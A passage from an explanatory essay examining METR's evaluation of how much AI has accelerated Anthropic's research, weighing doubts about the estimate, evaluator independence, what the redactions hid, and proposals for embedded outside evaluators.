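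The AI Futures Project was also surprised and moved its forecasts earlier. Its forecasters had read only the public version, so they were trusting METR's judgement as much as its data. If METR is wrong, they are wrong for the same reason, so their agreement shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

Other readers were easily persuaded. Patrick Wood, who introduces the German translation, keeps a personal estimate of how long AI's abilities take to double. After reading METR's report, he cut it from 3.1 months to 3.0. He noted that METR had used the word "acceleration" 153 times, but any 100-page report on acceleration would be likely to use the word often.

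### Reasons to doubt the doubling

METR listed several ways it could be wrong. The index covers well-specified tasks, which a computer or a language model can grade automatically. AI companies find these tasks easiest to train their models on, because the grade can serve as a reward. A company could therefore double its progress on them without getting any faster at deciding which experiments are worth running, which the agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues did badly at. But METR also noted that growth in the index had sometimes understated growth in models' real-world abilities.

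Anthropic's earlier progress may also have looked slower than it was. In the made-up example, Anthropic's models gained 10 points a year before October 2025 and 19 afterwards. If the early tests missed some progress and the models had really been gaining 13 points a year, the acceleration would be 19/13, or about 1.5, instead of 1.9. METR considered this as one explanation for why its estimate fell to 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Its other explanation was that Anthropic tunes its models to the tests less than other companies do, in which case the lower estimate could be the misleading one.

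The study also covers only one company. METR and Redwood Research had spent three weeks at OpenAI, but they were testing how it monitors its agents, which doesn't show how fast its research is going. A company that privately knew its research had barely sped up would probably have been slower to invite METR in, so the result may not hold for OpenAI, Google and Meta.

The timing also invites suspicion, because METR published two weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading, and an outside finding that the company had doubled its pace was good news for potential buyers. But METR kept control of its conclusions, so Anthropic could remove evidence from the public report but couldn't change an estimate from 1.3 to 2. Anthropic also removed much of what would have impressed investors, which would be a strange choice if it wanted the report to impress them, although investors may prefer a company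 that keeps its methods secret.

A harder problem is that evaluators and AI researchers belong to a small profession. They read the same forecasts and sometimes apply for jobs at each other's organisations, as a member of METR's team did. METR acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies. Even an honest evaluator who has spent years worrying that AI will automate AI research may find a researcher's account of it more convincing than an economist would.

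METR's record makes outright favouritism unlikely. It called Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, and in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) it said the company's July models might plausibly have crossed its early-warning threshold. But in both cases METR was urging Anthropic to take the risk from AI research more seriously, so its willingness to contradict the company doesn't show that it would notice an error they shared. A review of the same unredacted data by people who expect AI progress to stall would be a better test for shared errors.

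### How the findings bear on each explanation

It is now much harder to argue that Anthropic's talk of faster research is pure marketing. If Anthropic had made up the acceleration, it would have taken a large risk by showing its training records to people who had expected to find little. The finding gives less support to Anthropic's boldest statements, because METR didn't confirm that engineers do eight times as much useful work or that AI will soon build its successor alone.

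The figures also limit how much Anthropic can have exaggerated the pace of its progress. In October it had reported an acceleration of about 1.7. METR's range is 1.3 to 3, so Anthropic may have overstated the acceleration by up to about 31% or understated it by up to about 43%. This comparison can't detect a mistake in the test scores, though, because METR and Anthropic both used them.

There is now better evidence that insiders knew something others didn't. The unreleased models raised the estimate, and seeing the internal data changed the minds of people who already followed AI for a living. METR's staff reached a similar belief in an acceleration without working at Anthropic, which makes it less likely that the company's belief is explained by owning its shares or the excitement of working there. The effect of hiring people who already believe in an acceleration is harder to rule out,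 because the people who choose to work at METR are not a random sample either.

The private version of Anthropic's August risk report gives the clearest view yet of how the company's public statements compared with its beliefs. Brinsa reports that the public version described AI as making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

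The public statement matched Anthropic's best guess, so it was not a lie. But most readers would have imagined a figure further from 2, and they could not have known that Anthropic thought it might already have passed 2. This is the reverse of strategic amplification, because the company chose the wording that made its progress sound slower, in a document where a high figure could have brought extra duties.

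### What embedded evaluators could add

In September, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company, as part of what it calls its commitment to pacing the frontier. McCandlish said METR's assessment had begun well before this promise and was separate from it, but showed why such evaluators were a good idea.

One advantage is speed, because an evaluator who was already in the building could start work on the day the staff got the model. The oldest of the three recent unreleased models in METR's analysis finished training in July, and the public read about it in November. Brinsa argues that when a model helps to build its successor, this delay becomes the period in which oversight either happens or doesn't. If Anthropic is progressing at twice its old pace, those four months contained as much progress as eight months used to.

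They could also run experiments. To measure how much of the acceleration comes from AI, an evaluator could randomly assign some research projects to use last year's model for a month. Anthropic's researchers would probably hate this, and METR's second trial with programmers ran into trouble for the same reason. But even a small experiment would give better evidence than asking people to imagine their work without AI. An embedded team could also hold the company's sealed forecasts and open them when the results came in.

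Most of this would do the public little good if the company could still remove whatever it liked. An agreement could list in advance the few figures that evaluators may always publish, such as the growth rate with its uncertainty, the estimated share due to AI, and whether a model has crossed one of the company's thresholds. A competitor couldn't learn how to train a better model from any of these. For everything else, an independent referee could decide which redactions protect a real secret, and the evaluators could publish the rest after a year, when most of it would be too old to help a rival.

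Evaluators who work inside a company for years would eat lunch with the people they assess, hear the same rumours and perhaps come to share their expectations. Changing the team regularly would help, as would giving a second team the same data without showing it the first team's answer. If the two teams' errors have a correlation of 0.5, then by the formula for shared errors they are equivalent to only 2/1.5, or about 1.3, independent teams, so the second team should include some people who think the first is wrong.
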